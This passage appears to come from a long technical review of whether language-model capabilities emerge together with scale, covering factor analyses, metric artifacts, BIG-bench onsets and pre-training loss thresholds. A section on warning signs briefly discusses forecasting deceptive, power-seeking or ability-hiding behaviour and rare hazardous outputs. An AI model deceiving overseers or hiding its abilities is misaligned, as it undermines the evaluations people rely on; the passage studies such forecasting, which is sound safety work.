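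The eight skills were fairly stable. When Maimon and colleagues removed 30% of the models at random, all eight reappeared, rotated by less than 14 degrees from their original directions. Removing any one task rotated them by at most 2.4 degrees. With only six or seven factors, some skills merged or disappeared, but Maimon and colleagues don't claim that eight is the only correct number.

Maimon and colleagues' eight skills are uncorrelated because the method requires it, so they aren't evidence against a general ability. This requirement is a convention that lets the researchers describe the same pattern of scores using separate axes, much as a map describes a diagonal road using north and east. If all 44 tasks improved together, the method could still divide the improvement among several skills. The result therefore can't show that models acquire the eight skills independently, let alone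 at different times.

Ruan and colleagues come closest to testing whether θ leaps, because they compare their factors with training compute. They collected 77 pre-trained models from 21 families, with scores on eight benchmarks covering knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and multilingual ability. The first principal component, roughly a weighted average of all eight, explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together explained about 97%. Within each family, the first component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute. In the notation used above,

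$$\theta \approx k_f \log C + c_f$$

where *C* is training compute and *k_f* and *c_f* are constants for family *f*. The straight line explained over 90% of the variation within each family. Families differed in how efficiently they turned compute into ability.

They then used the first three components to predict scores on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent. Two were arithmetic, one was unscrambling words and one was answering questions in Persian. After fitting a sigmoid to weaker models, many of which scored only slightly above chance, they could often predict where stronger models' scores would start to rise rapidly. Predictions they had registered in advance also held for models released later. So rapid gains on these tasks did not require a jump in the underlying components.

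The onsets also seem to have been staggered. Ruan and colleagues planned to fit their curves to models trained with up to 8.4 × 10²² operations, but too many of those models were already close to perfect on the arithmetic tasks, so they had to cut the limit to a quarter of that. They kept the original limit for the other two tasks, presumably because models need more compute to learn them.

The straight lines are good evidence against a leap that lifts most of these benchmarks at once, since their weighted average would jump too. In the five-task example, the average would go from 40% to 80% in one step. The lines are weaker evidence against a smaller leap. Ruan and colleagues note that open model families typically come in only three to five sizes, and a straight line can fit so few points well even if ability rises unevenly between them. The average would also hide staggered jumps on individual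 benchmarks.

### What a strong general factor does and doesn't imply

In a principal component analysis of the 13 steadily improving models in the example, the first component explains about 72% of the variance. This is close to the 75% and 77% found in real data, even though the five tasks in the example take off one at a time, at even intervals. A strong general factor means that a model's scores on some tasks help predict its scores on others, not that the scores rose at the same moment.

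The example also has a second component, which explains about 19% of the variance and separates easy tasks from hard ones. The models differ in only one ability, but the second component appears because scores on easy tasks reach their ceiling while scores on hard ones are still near zero. Krakauer's second component separates GSM8K and HumanEval from MATH and GPQA Diamond, and he interprets it as a difference between carrying out procedures and reasoning. But GSM8K consists of school-level word problems, and MATH and GPQA Diamond are much harder, so his component could partly reflect difficulty too.

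He also finds that the correlations left between benchmarks after removing the general factor are mostly negative, averaging −0.24, and treats the stable negative ones as evidence of real trade-offs between abilities. The average is not good evidence for this. All five benchmarks load almost equally on the general factor, so each model's leftover scores must add up to roughly zero, and a high score on one requires low scores on others. With five benchmarks of similar variability, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25. The pairs that remain positively correlated could still be informative, but 19 models are too few to be confident about them.

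If θ did leap, a strong general factor would suggest that the effects would spread widely. If one ability underlies mathematics, coding and scientific knowledge, a leap in it would improve performance on every task in those subjects whose difficulty fell within the range of the leap. But if the abilities are separate, a leap in one might leave the others unchanged.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds that are hard to tell apart from benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks. In the "contingent" world, developers improve each ability separately because customers want all of them. The post cites a weak second component in the scores as slight evidence for the contingent world. Models that score highly on this component, notably Claude models, do well at tasks such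 as operating a computer but relatively badly at vision and advanced mathematics, which fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents. In a contingent world, a strong general factor would reflect how developers spread their effort, and a breakthrough in one ability would not automatically carry over to the rest.

Burnell and colleagues' results include a possible example of a large gain along one dimension. GPT-3's largest version and text-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model with instruction tuning, both have 175 billion parameters. The later model's factor score rose from 0.69 to 1.04 on comprehension and from 0.13 to 0.45 on text prediction, but from −0.02 to 3.11 on reasoning. Apart from its successor, text-davinci-003, no other model scored above 1.04 on reasoning. The gain was fairly broad, covering mathematics, abstract patterns and questions designed to expose false beliefs or social bias.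 But the parameter count did not change, so this comparison can't show whether larger models cause jumps. There are also no models in between, so the separate tasks could have improved at different points during the extra training. The two exceptional models may also largely explain why these tasks form a single factor, since two extreme cases among 29 can create strong correlations.

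## When the metric creates the jump

A score can jump even though the model has improved smoothly, because of how researchers mark the answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that this explains many reported emergent abilities. The marking also affects the scale at which a score jumps, so it can make two tasks seem to jump together or separately.

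### From single tokens to whole answers

Many benchmarks use exact match, which gives credit only if every token of the answer is right. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and a mistake on one token makes a mistake on another neither more nor less likely. Its chance of getting a whole answer of *L* tokens right is then

$$P(\text{exact match}) = p^L$$

For a 5-token answer, raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.9 lifts the score from 3% to 59%. For a 20-token answer, the score is only 12% when *p* is 0.9, but it reaches 36% at 0.95 and 82% at 0.99. On the longer task, the score barely changes as *p* climbs from 0.5 to 0.85, then rises rapidly.

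Token edit distance gives partial credit by counting the tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. Under the same assumptions, it is about *L*(1 − *p*), so it falls linearly as *p* rises. On the 20-token task, the expected distance falls from 10 to 2 as *p* goes from 0.5 to 0.9.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false. How much this matters depends on how mistakes cluster. A model might have learned a method that works perfectly on 90% of sums and produces nonsense on the rest. It would score about 90% whether the answers had 2 digits or 20, so longer answers would not delay its success.

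### One smooth gain, several take-off points

To connect *p* with model size, Schaeffer and colleagues assume for illustration that the loss per answer token falls as a power law in the number of parameters *N*. Since the loss is −ln *p*, the exact-match score becomes

$$P(N) = e^{-L\,(N/c)^{\alpha}}$$

where *c* is a constant and *α* is negative. The score passes 50% when the loss per token falls to about 0.69/*L*, so an answer four times as long needs a loss four times as low. In the table, the loss halves from each row to the next.

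| Loss per token | Chance that a token is right | Exact match, 5 tokens | Exact match, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 50% | 3% | under 0.01% |
| 0.35 | 71% | 18% | 0.1% |
| 0.17 | 84% | 42% | 3% |
| 0.087 | 92% | 65% | 18% |
| 0.043 | 96% | 81% | 42% |
| 0.022 | 98% | 90% | 65% |
| 0.011 | 99% | 95% | 81% |

The 20-token column repeats the 5-token column two rows later. If halving the loss takes four times as many parameters, the longer task passes 50% at a model size 16 times larger. On a graph with a logarithmic scale for parameters, the two curves have the same shape, but the curve for the longer task is shifted toward larger models. Its rise looks more sudden because it follows a longer flat stretch.

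Answer length therefore acts like the difficulty *b_i* in the model with a single ability θ. Even if θ never jumps, scores on ten tasks with 5-token answers would jump together, while scores on ten tasks with answers of very different lengths would jump one by one.

The example assumes that both tasks have the same loss per token. Real tasks won't, so answer length alone can't predict the order of onsets. But researchers can check whether length explains a cluster of onsets by including tasks with answers of many lengths and scoring individual tokens as well as whole answers.

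### Three tests of the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues first rescored GPT-3's arithmetic. They tested the four sizes then available, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying pairs of two-digit numbers and adding pairs of four-digit numbers. With exact match, scores on answers of four or five digits stayed low and then jumped as model size increased, but performance improved gradually when they scored the same outputs by token edit distance.

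They also added more questions to the tests. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will usually score zero on a 100-question test. With more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance, and exact-match accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as *p^L* predicts.

Berti and colleagues deny that the jump has disappeared. They point out that 4237 + 5487 is 9724, and that edit distance would treat the answer 2724 as one small mistake although it is off by 7,000. They also object that the plots for the longer tests use a logarithmic scale for accuracy, on which a rise from 10% to 100% looks no bigger than one from 1% to 10%. They are right that a large practical gain remains, but the logarithmic plots also show that the smaller models had some measurable ability. The plots can't establish that the improvement was smooth throughout, because there is no model between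 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters.

A change of metric explains only part of the jump in the older results for three-digit addition. Accuracy stayed near zero in the smaller models, then rose from 8% to 80% between the two largest. If each answer has four digits and the errors are independent, the chance of getting a single digit right rose from 53% to 95%. This looks much less like a jump, but it is still a fast improvement, since it implies that the loss on the answers fell about elevenfold between those two models. Kaplan and colleagues' law predicts that average loss on ordinary text falls by only about 18% over the same range. The scoring rule can explain the flat start, but not why the models improved so much faster at addition than at predicting text in general.

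For their second test, Schaeffer and colleagues surveyed BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. They computed an emergence score by dividing the range of a task's scores by the typical change between one model size and the next. At most 5 of the 39 metrics showed possible emergence. In a separate list that Jason Wei had annotated by hand, two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities. Multiple-choice grade gives full credit if the model assigns the correct option the highest probability and none otherwise.

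The 92% would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-bench tasks that use those two metrics, since popular metrics will account for many of the jumps whether or not they create them. Berti and colleagues also think the survey's threshold, an emergence score above 100, was too high. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get an emergence score of only 8.5, though most people would call the rise from 20% to 90% a jump. But the survey covered about 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families, and searching that many results will turn up some jumps by chance. Schaeffer and colleagues put the number of combinations at about a million, although their figures multiply to 88,000.

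Schaeffer and colleagues could rescore Google's LaMDA models directly because BIG-bench includes their outputs. On some tasks, performance jumped under multiple-choice grade but not under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer. Berti and colleagues count just three tasks where changing the metric removed the signs of emergence.

For the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues created jumps on purpose in networks that process images. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the number of photographs with an error below a fixed cutoff jumped. Networks that classify handwritten characters also improved gradually on single images, but seemed to improve suddenly when they were scored on whether they classified every image in a short sequence correctly.

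The image network results show that a scoring rule alone can create a jump. They don't show that a scoring rule caused any particular jump in a language model, and Schaeffer and colleagues say they do not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

On a multiple-choice question the model doesn't need a string of correct tokens, so *p^L* does not apply. There is still a threshold. If a question has two options, raising the probability of the correct one from 49% to 51% turns a score of zero into full marks, while the Brier score barely changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* writes the general case as

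$$A_s = P(Z_s > \tau)$$

Here *Z_s* is a continuous score for a model of scale *s*, *τ* is the threshold, and *A_s* is the reported benchmark score. As with questions of similar difficulty, the benchmark score jumps only if most questions cross the threshold at about the same scale.

The point at which a model starts answering a multiple-choice question correctly also depends on how it divides probability among the wrong options. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a four-option question on which the model assigns 40% probability to the correct answer. The model answers correctly if the other 60% is spread evenly across the wrong options, but incorrectly if it all falls on one of them.

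"Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?" tested five model families on twelve benchmarks and measured how closely performance on each question followed training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. That share fell to about 40% when the probability was calculated relative to the listed options only, and converting the result to accuracy lowered the share further. The Brier score, a continuous metric, did not restore the lost predictability because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. A continuous metric can therefore smooth a curve without making it easier to forecast.

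These fluctuations do not average out over a benchmark, because a shift in probability between two wrong options matters only when one of them is close to overtaking the correct answer. Wei and colleagues had already seen how this can delay an onset. On one set of tasks, larger models gave higher probabilities to both the right and the wrong answers, until those probabilities diverged slightly above 10²² operations of training compute.

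Scores on two benchmarks could jump at different scales even if the material is equally hard, because one benchmark has more tempting wrong answers. This difference in timing would have little to do with ability. Rewriting the answer options could change the scale at which a jump appears without any change to the models.

### What a smooth curve leaves open

In 2022, before the work on arithmetic, Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda pointed out seven BIG-bench tasks on which performance rose sharply at a certain model size. On the same tasks, the log-likelihood of the correct answer (the logarithm of the probability the model gave it) rose smoothly. The comments on their post include a useful argument about what this implies about the model's internals.

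One commenter took the smooth curves as good evidence that the models themselves had changed smoothly, and that the abruptness came from their behaviour or its evaluation. Another replied that when one measure is smooth and another abrupt, the curves don't show which one reflects the model's internal changes. The second commenter cited induction heads, parts of a network that help it copy earlier patterns. These heads form abruptly during training but leave only a small bump in the average loss.

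The first commenter answered that the bump is small because copying contributes little to the loss on all text. On passages where copying matters, loss and accuracy improve together. This explanation doesn't seem to apply to BIG-bench, where the smooth and abrupt measures come from the same questions, so a large hidden leap on those seven tasks is less likely. The commenter also acknowledged that a gradual improvement could be the sum of many tiny, discrete changes inside the model. Those changes would have to be spread out to produce a smooth curve, so the curve would be compatible with staggered internal jumps but not with one big simultaneous jump in the log-likelihoods.

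The selection of tasks is also a problem, because Perez and Nanda showed smooth curves for tasks that had jumped but left out the curves for tasks that had stayed flat. If log-likelihood rises smoothly on every task, a smooth rise can't be used to predict which task will jump next.

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) goes further, arguing, according to Berti and colleagues, that no accuracy curve, smooth or abrupt, can show whether an ability is emergent in the sense used in physics and biology. To show that, researchers would have to find a simpler mechanism inside the network that explains the behaviour without reference to every parameter. This definition is stricter than Wei and colleagues', and no one has tested most of the abilities on their list this way.

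### Jumps that survive other metrics

Wei and colleagues found four tasks that jumped even with partial credit: modular arithmetic, naming chemical elements, translating between French and English, and converting text into phonetic symbols. Berti and colleagues treat these as evidence that some emergence is real. But partial credit does not guarantee a linear score. Translation researchers often use BLEU, which rewards runs of one to four words that match a reference translation. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BLEU combines the match rates for the four lengths by multiplying them, so an output with no matching four-word run can score zero, however many single words match. In their simulations, BLEU falls sharply as the error rate per token rises from 5% to 10%. A jump in BLEU on French translation is therefore only weak evidence that the metric didn't create the jump.

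Stronger evidence comes from studies that use probabilities or loss. Du and colleagues still found jumps with the Brier score, and Zhao and colleagues found distinct groups of successful and unsuccessful training runs with a continuous error score. Berti and colleagues also describe a study by Gu and colleagues (2025), who mixed a small set of invented biographies into a large amount of web text. Below a critical share of biographies, a model memorised almost none of the facts, even after seeing each one thousands of times. Memorisation also changed abruptly as model size increased. Both transitions appeared in the loss on held-out text, so a pass mark cannot have caused them. But they involve only one kind of learning, so they do not show that different abilities would appear at the same model size.

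*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous statistics of a small model's output, including word length and vocabulary, shifted abruptly at the same time during training. This is good evidence of a real change in the model's output, but weaker evidence that separate capabilities jump together, because vocabulary and word length are closely connected and a single change in the output could alter both.

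However, a larger comparison by Sun and Wang (2025), as reported by Berti and colleagues, examined 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. None of the twelve benchmarks showed the classic pattern of flat scores followed by a sharp rise as parameter count grew, even though most of them use ordinary accuracy or similar metrics. But the fitted curves pool models with different data and training, which could hide jumps if individual model families jump at different sizes.

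*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not others, and that researchers still don't know which jumps in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms. Much of the evidence it cites for sharp transitions comes from within single training runs, whereas Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo wrote about finished models of different sizes. A sharp change between two checkpoints can therefore be real without contradicting their account of jumps between model sizes.

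### When only the whole answer counts

For many purposes, an all-or-nothing metric is the right one. A program with one wrong character may not run, and one false step can ruin a proof. Wei makes the same point about multi-step arithmetic in his post *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, where one failed step can spoil the answer. Havlík (2025) argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that plotting progress on a continuous metric doesn't change the fact that a model has acquired an ability. Even Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo accept that the best metric may depend on what people value.

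This limits what *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* implies for the sharp left turn. One participant in a forum discussion of the paper called its result some evidence against the idea that important abilities "will suddenly click together at some level". The result is evidence against a sudden internal change on the tasks tested, but abilities could still become useful together. Suppose tasks in chemistry, programming and fraud each require 100 correct steps, and a model's reliability per step improves smoothly in all three fields. The model would complete fewer than 1% of the tasks at 95% reliability, about 37% at 99%, and about 90% at 99.9%. People affected by the model would experience a joint jump in all three fields without a sudden jump in any general ability.

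Whether real tasks behave like this again depends on whether their steps are independent. An agent, a model that acts over many steps, may notice a mistake and correct it, so that one failed step doesn't make the whole task fail. Steps may also succeed or fail together. Researchers have used the multiplication rule to estimate the chance of success on long tasks. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a study by Phuong and colleagues (2024), who divided tasks into milestones and ran an agent ten times from a prepared starting point at each one. On a task with four milestones, two of Google's Gemini models failed every unguided run. From this, Phuong and colleagues calculated an upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance of completing the whole task.

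That number may be unreliable. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* also notes a report by Højmark and colleagues (2024) that estimates based on milestones can be lower than the success rate on complete tasks. We would expect this error if runs that go well at one stage are more likely to go well at the next. A prepared starting point may also differ from the situation an agent would create for itself. If the estimates are too low, a prediction based on *p^L* could put the point where models start to succeed at a long task too late.

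### Log-likelihood as a warning

Perez and Nanda hoped that smooth log-likelihoods would reveal dangerous behaviour before it became common. If the probability of deceptive or power-seeking answers rose steadily with model size, researchers would have a reason to worry while models still rarely produced them, and might have time to test remedies. They later clarified that such trends might show whether a sharp left turn towards misalignment would occur, but not exactly when.

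A rising log-likelihood alone is a weak signal, because larger models write more coherently and may give a higher probability to any coherent answer, harmful or not. Researchers should therefore compare the log-likelihood of the harmful answer with that of harmless answers of similar quality. Trends can also reverse, as the probabilities of the wrong answers did in Wei and colleagues' data.

Scores can also stay flat as models grow because the prompt fails to bring out an ability they have. One commenter gave the example of Web of Lies, a BIG-bench task on which Google's PaLM models of every size scored about 50%, no better than guessing. When researchers prompted the models to reason step by step, scores rose with size from about 45% to nearly 100%.

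Another participant in the discussion suggested a fair test of the proposal. A forecaster who has not seen the large models' results would use the definition of success and the probabilities from smaller models to predict where accuracy would rise sharply. Finding a smooth curve afterwards is much easier, because the researcher already knows which task to examine.

Log-likelihood is hardest to apply to behaviours without a reference answer. A sum has one correct result, whose log-likelihood is easy to calculate, but there is no single text a model must produce to hide its abilities or break into a computer. One commenter asked what the equivalent measure would be for such behaviours. Researchers could measure the probability of a particular deceptive sentence, but a model might deceive people in many other words.

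Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) have since developed a partial answer in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They define a query's elicitation probability as the share of a model's possible outputs that show a given behaviour. A researcher can estimate it by sampling many outputs and counting those that show the behaviour, which requires a rule for recognising the behaviour but no reference answer. Because sampling takes a lot of compute, they mostly used two substitutes that take less: the probability of one specific harmful output, and the probability of a revealing keyword within it. The first is quick to calculate but may not reflect how likely the model is to produce harmful outputs that are worded differently. The second assumes that an attacker can write the beginning of the model's answer.

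They then used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability in sets of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The method takes the ten riskiest queries in the small set, fits a straight line to a transformed version of their probabilities against the logarithm of the number of queries, and extends the line. In tests on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Forecasts that are too low are the more dangerous error in a safety test, and this method made them in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

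This is progress on behaviours that are hard to score, but the forecasts cover more queries to the same model, not larger models. To warn of a jump with scale, researchers would need to estimate elicitation probabilities for a series of models and show that the trend predicts results for a larger one. To warn of a joint jump, they would have to do this for many behaviours and compare the predicted onsets. Rare behaviours require many samples. If a model shows a behaviour once in 10,000 outputs, a researcher needs about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If none of the smaller models shows the behaviour in sampling, researchers have no trend to extend.

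## Where tasks take off as models grow

In their 2022 survey of emergent abilities, Wei and colleagues recorded the training compute and parameter count at which each ability first appeared. They wanted to show that such abilities exist, not to compare their timing, but their list is a natural place to look for abilities that appear at the same scale. The table lists its 22 entries in order of compute.

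| Training compute (operations) | Model | What appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 8.9 × 10¹⁹ | LaMDA, 40 million parameters | Benefit from writing out the working in 8-digit addition, after training on it |
| 1.3 × 10²² | Gopher, 7.1 billion | Recognising toxic comments; checking facts against a supplied text |
| 1.4 × 10²² | EleutherAI, 6 billion | Benefit from "ask me anything" prompting |
| 2.3 × 10²² | GPT-3, 13 billion | 3-digit addition and subtraction |
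| 3.3 × 10²² | T5, 11 billion | Using the model itself as a search index |
| 1.3 × 10²³ | LaMDA, 68 billion | Benefit from step-by-step reasoning on maths word problems; benefit from "self-consistency", a way of combining several attempts |
| 1.3 × 10²³ | FLAN, 68 billion | Benefit from training to follow instructions |
| 2.6 × 10²³ | Anthropic, 52 billion | Judging whether its own answers are true |
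| 2.9 × 10²³ | PaLM, 62 billion | Benefit from step-by-step reasoning on StrategyQA and in several languages |
| 3.1 × 10²³ | GPT-3, 175 billion | 4- and 5-digit addition and subtraction; MMLU; applying words such as "north" in a text grid; benefit from two further reasoning prompts |
| 5.0 × 10²³ | Gopher, 280 billion | TruthfulQA; MMLU (26 topics); benefit from explanations in the prompt |
| 5.0 × 10²³ | Chinchilla, 70 billion | MMLU (30 topics) |
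| 2.5 × 10²⁴ | PaLM, 540 billion | Word in Context |

Only nine of the entries are tasks. The other 13 are techniques, and the onset of each is the point at which it starts to help.

Training compute grows about 28,000-fold from the first entry to the last. The first entry is unusual because researchers trained that model on addition itself. Without it, compute still varies about 190-fold and parameters about 90-fold.

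Fifteen of the 22 entries, though, fall between 1.3 × 10²³ and 5 × 10²³ operations, a range of less than fourfold. Most developers' largest models also happened to be in this range, so the clustering may not reflect a joint jump. Ten of the fifteen entries come from the largest model in a family. The next-largest model used far less compute, about a fourteenth as much for GPT-3, a forty-third for Gopher and a sixty-sixth for Chinchilla. Chinchilla's 7-billion-parameter model scores at chance on MMLU and the 70-billion one scores above chance, so the true onset could lie anywhere between roughly 10²² and 5 × 10²³ operations.

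Pooling several model families also makes onsets harder to compare. Performance on one BIG-bench arithmetic test takes off at about 2 × 10²² training operations in GPT-3 and 10²³ in LaMDA. If the onset of a single task can differ fivefold between families, a cluster of tasks from several families with onsets within a factor of four is weak evidence that those tasks jump together.

Comparisons within a model family are more reliable, and they show tasks taking off at different sizes. GPT-3 learned to add three-digit numbers between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, and four- and five-digit numbers only after 13 billion. These may be one skill, since longer answers are harder to get entirely right. Gopher could recognise toxic comments by 7.1 billion parameters, but it beat chance on TruthfulQA and MMLU only at 280 billion. In PaLM, step-by-step reasoning helped on StrategyQA by 62 billion parameters,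 but performance on Word in Context didn't take off until 540 billion.

The survey's best candidate for a joint jump comes from LaMDA, which has 13 sizes. On six BIG-bench tasks, including word unscrambling and a modified form of arithmetic, models with fewer than roughly 30 billion parameters scored close to chance and larger ones did much better. The scoring method does not fully explain this rise. On the three tasks that require a written answer, the loss on the correct answer was already falling among the smaller models, but it began to fall faster at about the point where scores rose. However, Wei and colleagues chose these six tasks because they were emergent in LaMDA. The models on either side of the rise, at 29 and 69 billion parameters, also differ fivefold in compute, so the tasks could have started to improve at points that far apart without the results showing it.

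On MMLU, a wide gap between model sizes can make whole subjects appear to take off together. The 7-billion-parameter Gopher and Chinchilla models score at chance in all four of its subject groups. The largest models score above chance in all four, with the widest margins in the humanities and social sciences and the narrowest in science and mathematics. We can't tell whether the four groups improved at the same point, because neither family has a model between these sizes.

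### What BIG-bench adds

BIG-bench covers far more tasks. Its developers gave each task a "breakthroughness" score, which divides the range of results across model sizes by the median change between neighbouring sizes. Schaeffer and colleagues later used the same formula for their emergence score. If five successively larger models score 10, 11, 12, 13 and 60, the range is 50 and the median change is 1, so breakthroughness is 50. If the scores instead climb from 10 to 60 in equal steps, breakthroughness is 4. A second score, "linearity", divides the range by the root-mean-square change. One big step inflates that change, so linearity is higher for the steady climb (4) than for the sudden jump (about 2).

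Neither score shows the model size at which a task jumped. Two tasks with a breakthroughness of 50 may have jumped at opposite ends of the range of sizes, so ranking tasks this way can't show whether they jumped together.

Wei and colleagues sorted the tasks in a way that gives a rough order. Two of them went through all 210 tasks by hand and decided whether each improved smoothly or stayed near chance until some model did substantially better. The last column gives an arithmetic example of each pattern.

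| Pattern | Tasks | Share | Arithmetic example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improves smoothly | 58 | 28% | Simple arithmetic |
| Takes off with GPT-3 or LaMDA | 25 | 12% | Modified arithmetic |
| Takes off only with PaLM | 42 | 20% | Elementary maths questions |
| No model beats chance | 45 | 21% | Multi-step arithmetic |
| Other | 40 | 19% | A test that took off at about 1 billion parameters |

About a third of the tasks were therefore emergent, but they emerged at different points, including some that sound alike. Among the logic tasks, for example, logical deduction emerged with GPT-3 or LaMDA, logic grid puzzles and logical fallacy detection emerged only with PaLM, and no model beat chance on a test of formal fallacies. These tasks also differ in format and scoring, so the comparison doesn't isolate differences in skill. But if one general improvement had raised performance on everything that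 depends on logic, we would expect more of these tasks to emerge together.

A task's subject was also a poor predictor of whether performance would jump. BIG-bench's developers found that tasks with abrupt gains often involve several steps or a brittle metric, while those with steady gains tend to draw on knowledge. When Wei and colleagues sorted tasks by label, the labels with the highest share of emergent tasks included analogical reasoning, truthfulness and emotional understanding. The shares for logical and causal reasoning were unremarkable, and the share for mathematics was relatively low. Many multi-step tasks had not taken off at all. Most labels covered fewer than 20 tasks, and Wei and colleagues saw no clear trend.

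### The gap between two PaLM models

The 42 tasks that took off only with PaLM range from debugging programs to understanding fables. Because PaLM came in only three sizes (8, 62 and 540 billion parameters), these tasks could look like the broadest joint jump on record even if they took off at different points between those sizes.

Wei and colleagues list 14 of the 42 tasks as ones where the 62-billion-parameter model already beat chance. If their list is complete, the other 28 took off somewhere between 62 and 540 billion parameters, an almost ninefold increase in both parameters and compute. Tests of the three PaLM models would give the same list whether those 28 onsets were spread evenly through that range, with one new task taking off for every 8% increase in parameters, or all came together at 200 billion.

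The PaLM results rule out that all the tasks jumped at one point, since 14 had taken off by 62 billion parameters and 45 still had not by 540 billion. Some tasks may still have jumped together between those two sizes. Such a jump would leave the hardest tasks at zero, as in the model with a single ability θ.

### Lining models up by loss

Training compute is a poor guide to how models from different families compare. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM used slightly less compute than the largest GPT-3 and about half as much as the largest LaMDA, yet it was the only one of the three to beat chance on those 14 tasks. Wei and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because PaLM's training data had more code and more languages, and because PaLM splits numbers into digits.

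Pre-training loss is the obvious alternative. Du, Zeng and colleagues (*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, 2024) trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same tokens and architecture. The three main models have 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, and each trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. The researchers tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, which gives around 60 or 70 points per run, compared with three in total for PaLM.

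They used 12 datasets, covering six kinds of test in each language.

| Kind of test | English | Chinese | As loss falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | TriviaQA | NLPCC-KBQA | Improves from the start |
| Choosing what happens next | HellaSwag | ClozeT | Improves from the start |
| Reading comprehension | RACE | C3 | Improves from the start |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | WinoGrande | CLUEWSC | Improves from the start |
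| Exam questions | MMLU | C-Eval | At chance until about 2.2 |
| Maths word problems | GSM8K | GSM8K-Chinese | At chance until about 2.2 |

Du and colleagues found that models of different sizes scored about the same on all 12 datasets when they had the same loss. When they plotted scores against compute instead, the curves differed by model size on most tasks. Another 28 small models, each trained on at most 500 billion tokens, stayed close to chance on the four harder datasets.

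The common threshold is the strongest evidence that different tasks take off at the same point. Exam questions and word problems differ in both content and answer format. A model picks one of four options for an exam question but writes out its reasoning and a number for a word problem. Because these are dense checkpoints from controlled runs, a missing model size can't explain the common threshold.

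The choice of metric doesn't seem to explain it either, at least for the exam questions. Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval using the probability the model gave to the correct option, and this too stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score, for which lower is better, fell before then, but only because the models became less overconfident. On a four-option test, a model that always puts 100% on option A gets 1.5 and one that gives every option 25% gets 0.75, even though neither model's answers depend on the question. The models' scores stayed at or above 0.75 during the early improvement. Du and colleagues did not run a similar check on the word problems, which they scored by exact match.

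### How much the common threshold shows

Scores on the four datasets start to improve at 2.2, but they don't jump. Du and colleagues describe them as climbing gradually after that point, much like scores on the other eight. The graph for each of the four has a flat stretch followed by a slope. That fits a version of the sharp left turn in which capabilities generalise together but gradually. In a joint jump, the slope would also have to be steep and then level off.

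The other eight datasets are evidence against a general leap. If some broad ability had improved suddenly at a loss of 2.2, scores on reading comprehension and general knowledge should have started rising faster there too. Instead, they rose in nearly a straight line as loss fell, with correlations between −0.96 and −0.99. Plotting scores against loss could hide a leap that also made the loss drop suddenly, but average loss normally falls smoothly.

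The four datasets also test essentially two abilities, exam knowledge and multi-step arithmetic word problems. GSM8K-Chinese is a translation of GSM8K, and C-Eval is a Chinese counterpart of MMLU. A model trained on both languages would probably learn the same kind of problem at similar points in each.

Two onsets can easily coincide by chance. If onsets fall at random within a range of loss 0.6 wide, two of them will land within 0.1 of each other about 31% of the time, while four independent ones will all land within 0.1 less than 2% of the time. Onsets this close together are therefore only suggestive evidence when there are two abilities, though they would be convincing with four separate ones.

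Du and colleagues also tested three BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent, and found a tipping point in each. They don't claim that these tipping points occur at a pretraining loss of 2.2. They also couldn't repeat the main result on other developers' models, because even the largest Pythia model performs at chance on MMLU and GSM8K, and Meta did not release LLaMA's intermediate checkpoints.

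### The same tests on other models

OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of LLaMA, does have intermediate checkpoints. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used those of its 3-, 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions and located each onset by fitting a line with a bend in it:

$$\text{score} = A\,\max(E - L,\,0) + B$$

Here *L* is the model's pre-training loss, *B* is the score at chance, and *A* is the rate of improvement once the loss drops below *E*, the onset.

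The word problems in GSM8K and the exam questions in MMLU no longer take off at the same loss. GSM8K takes off at 1.98 and MMLU at 1.81. By Kaplan and colleagues' law, reaching the lower loss would take about six times as much compute, though this conversion is rough because the law comes from other models. The early onset of GSM8K is a little uncertain because three checkpoints that count as past it still scored under 3%, and a model could get 2.6% by always giving the most common answer in the training set.

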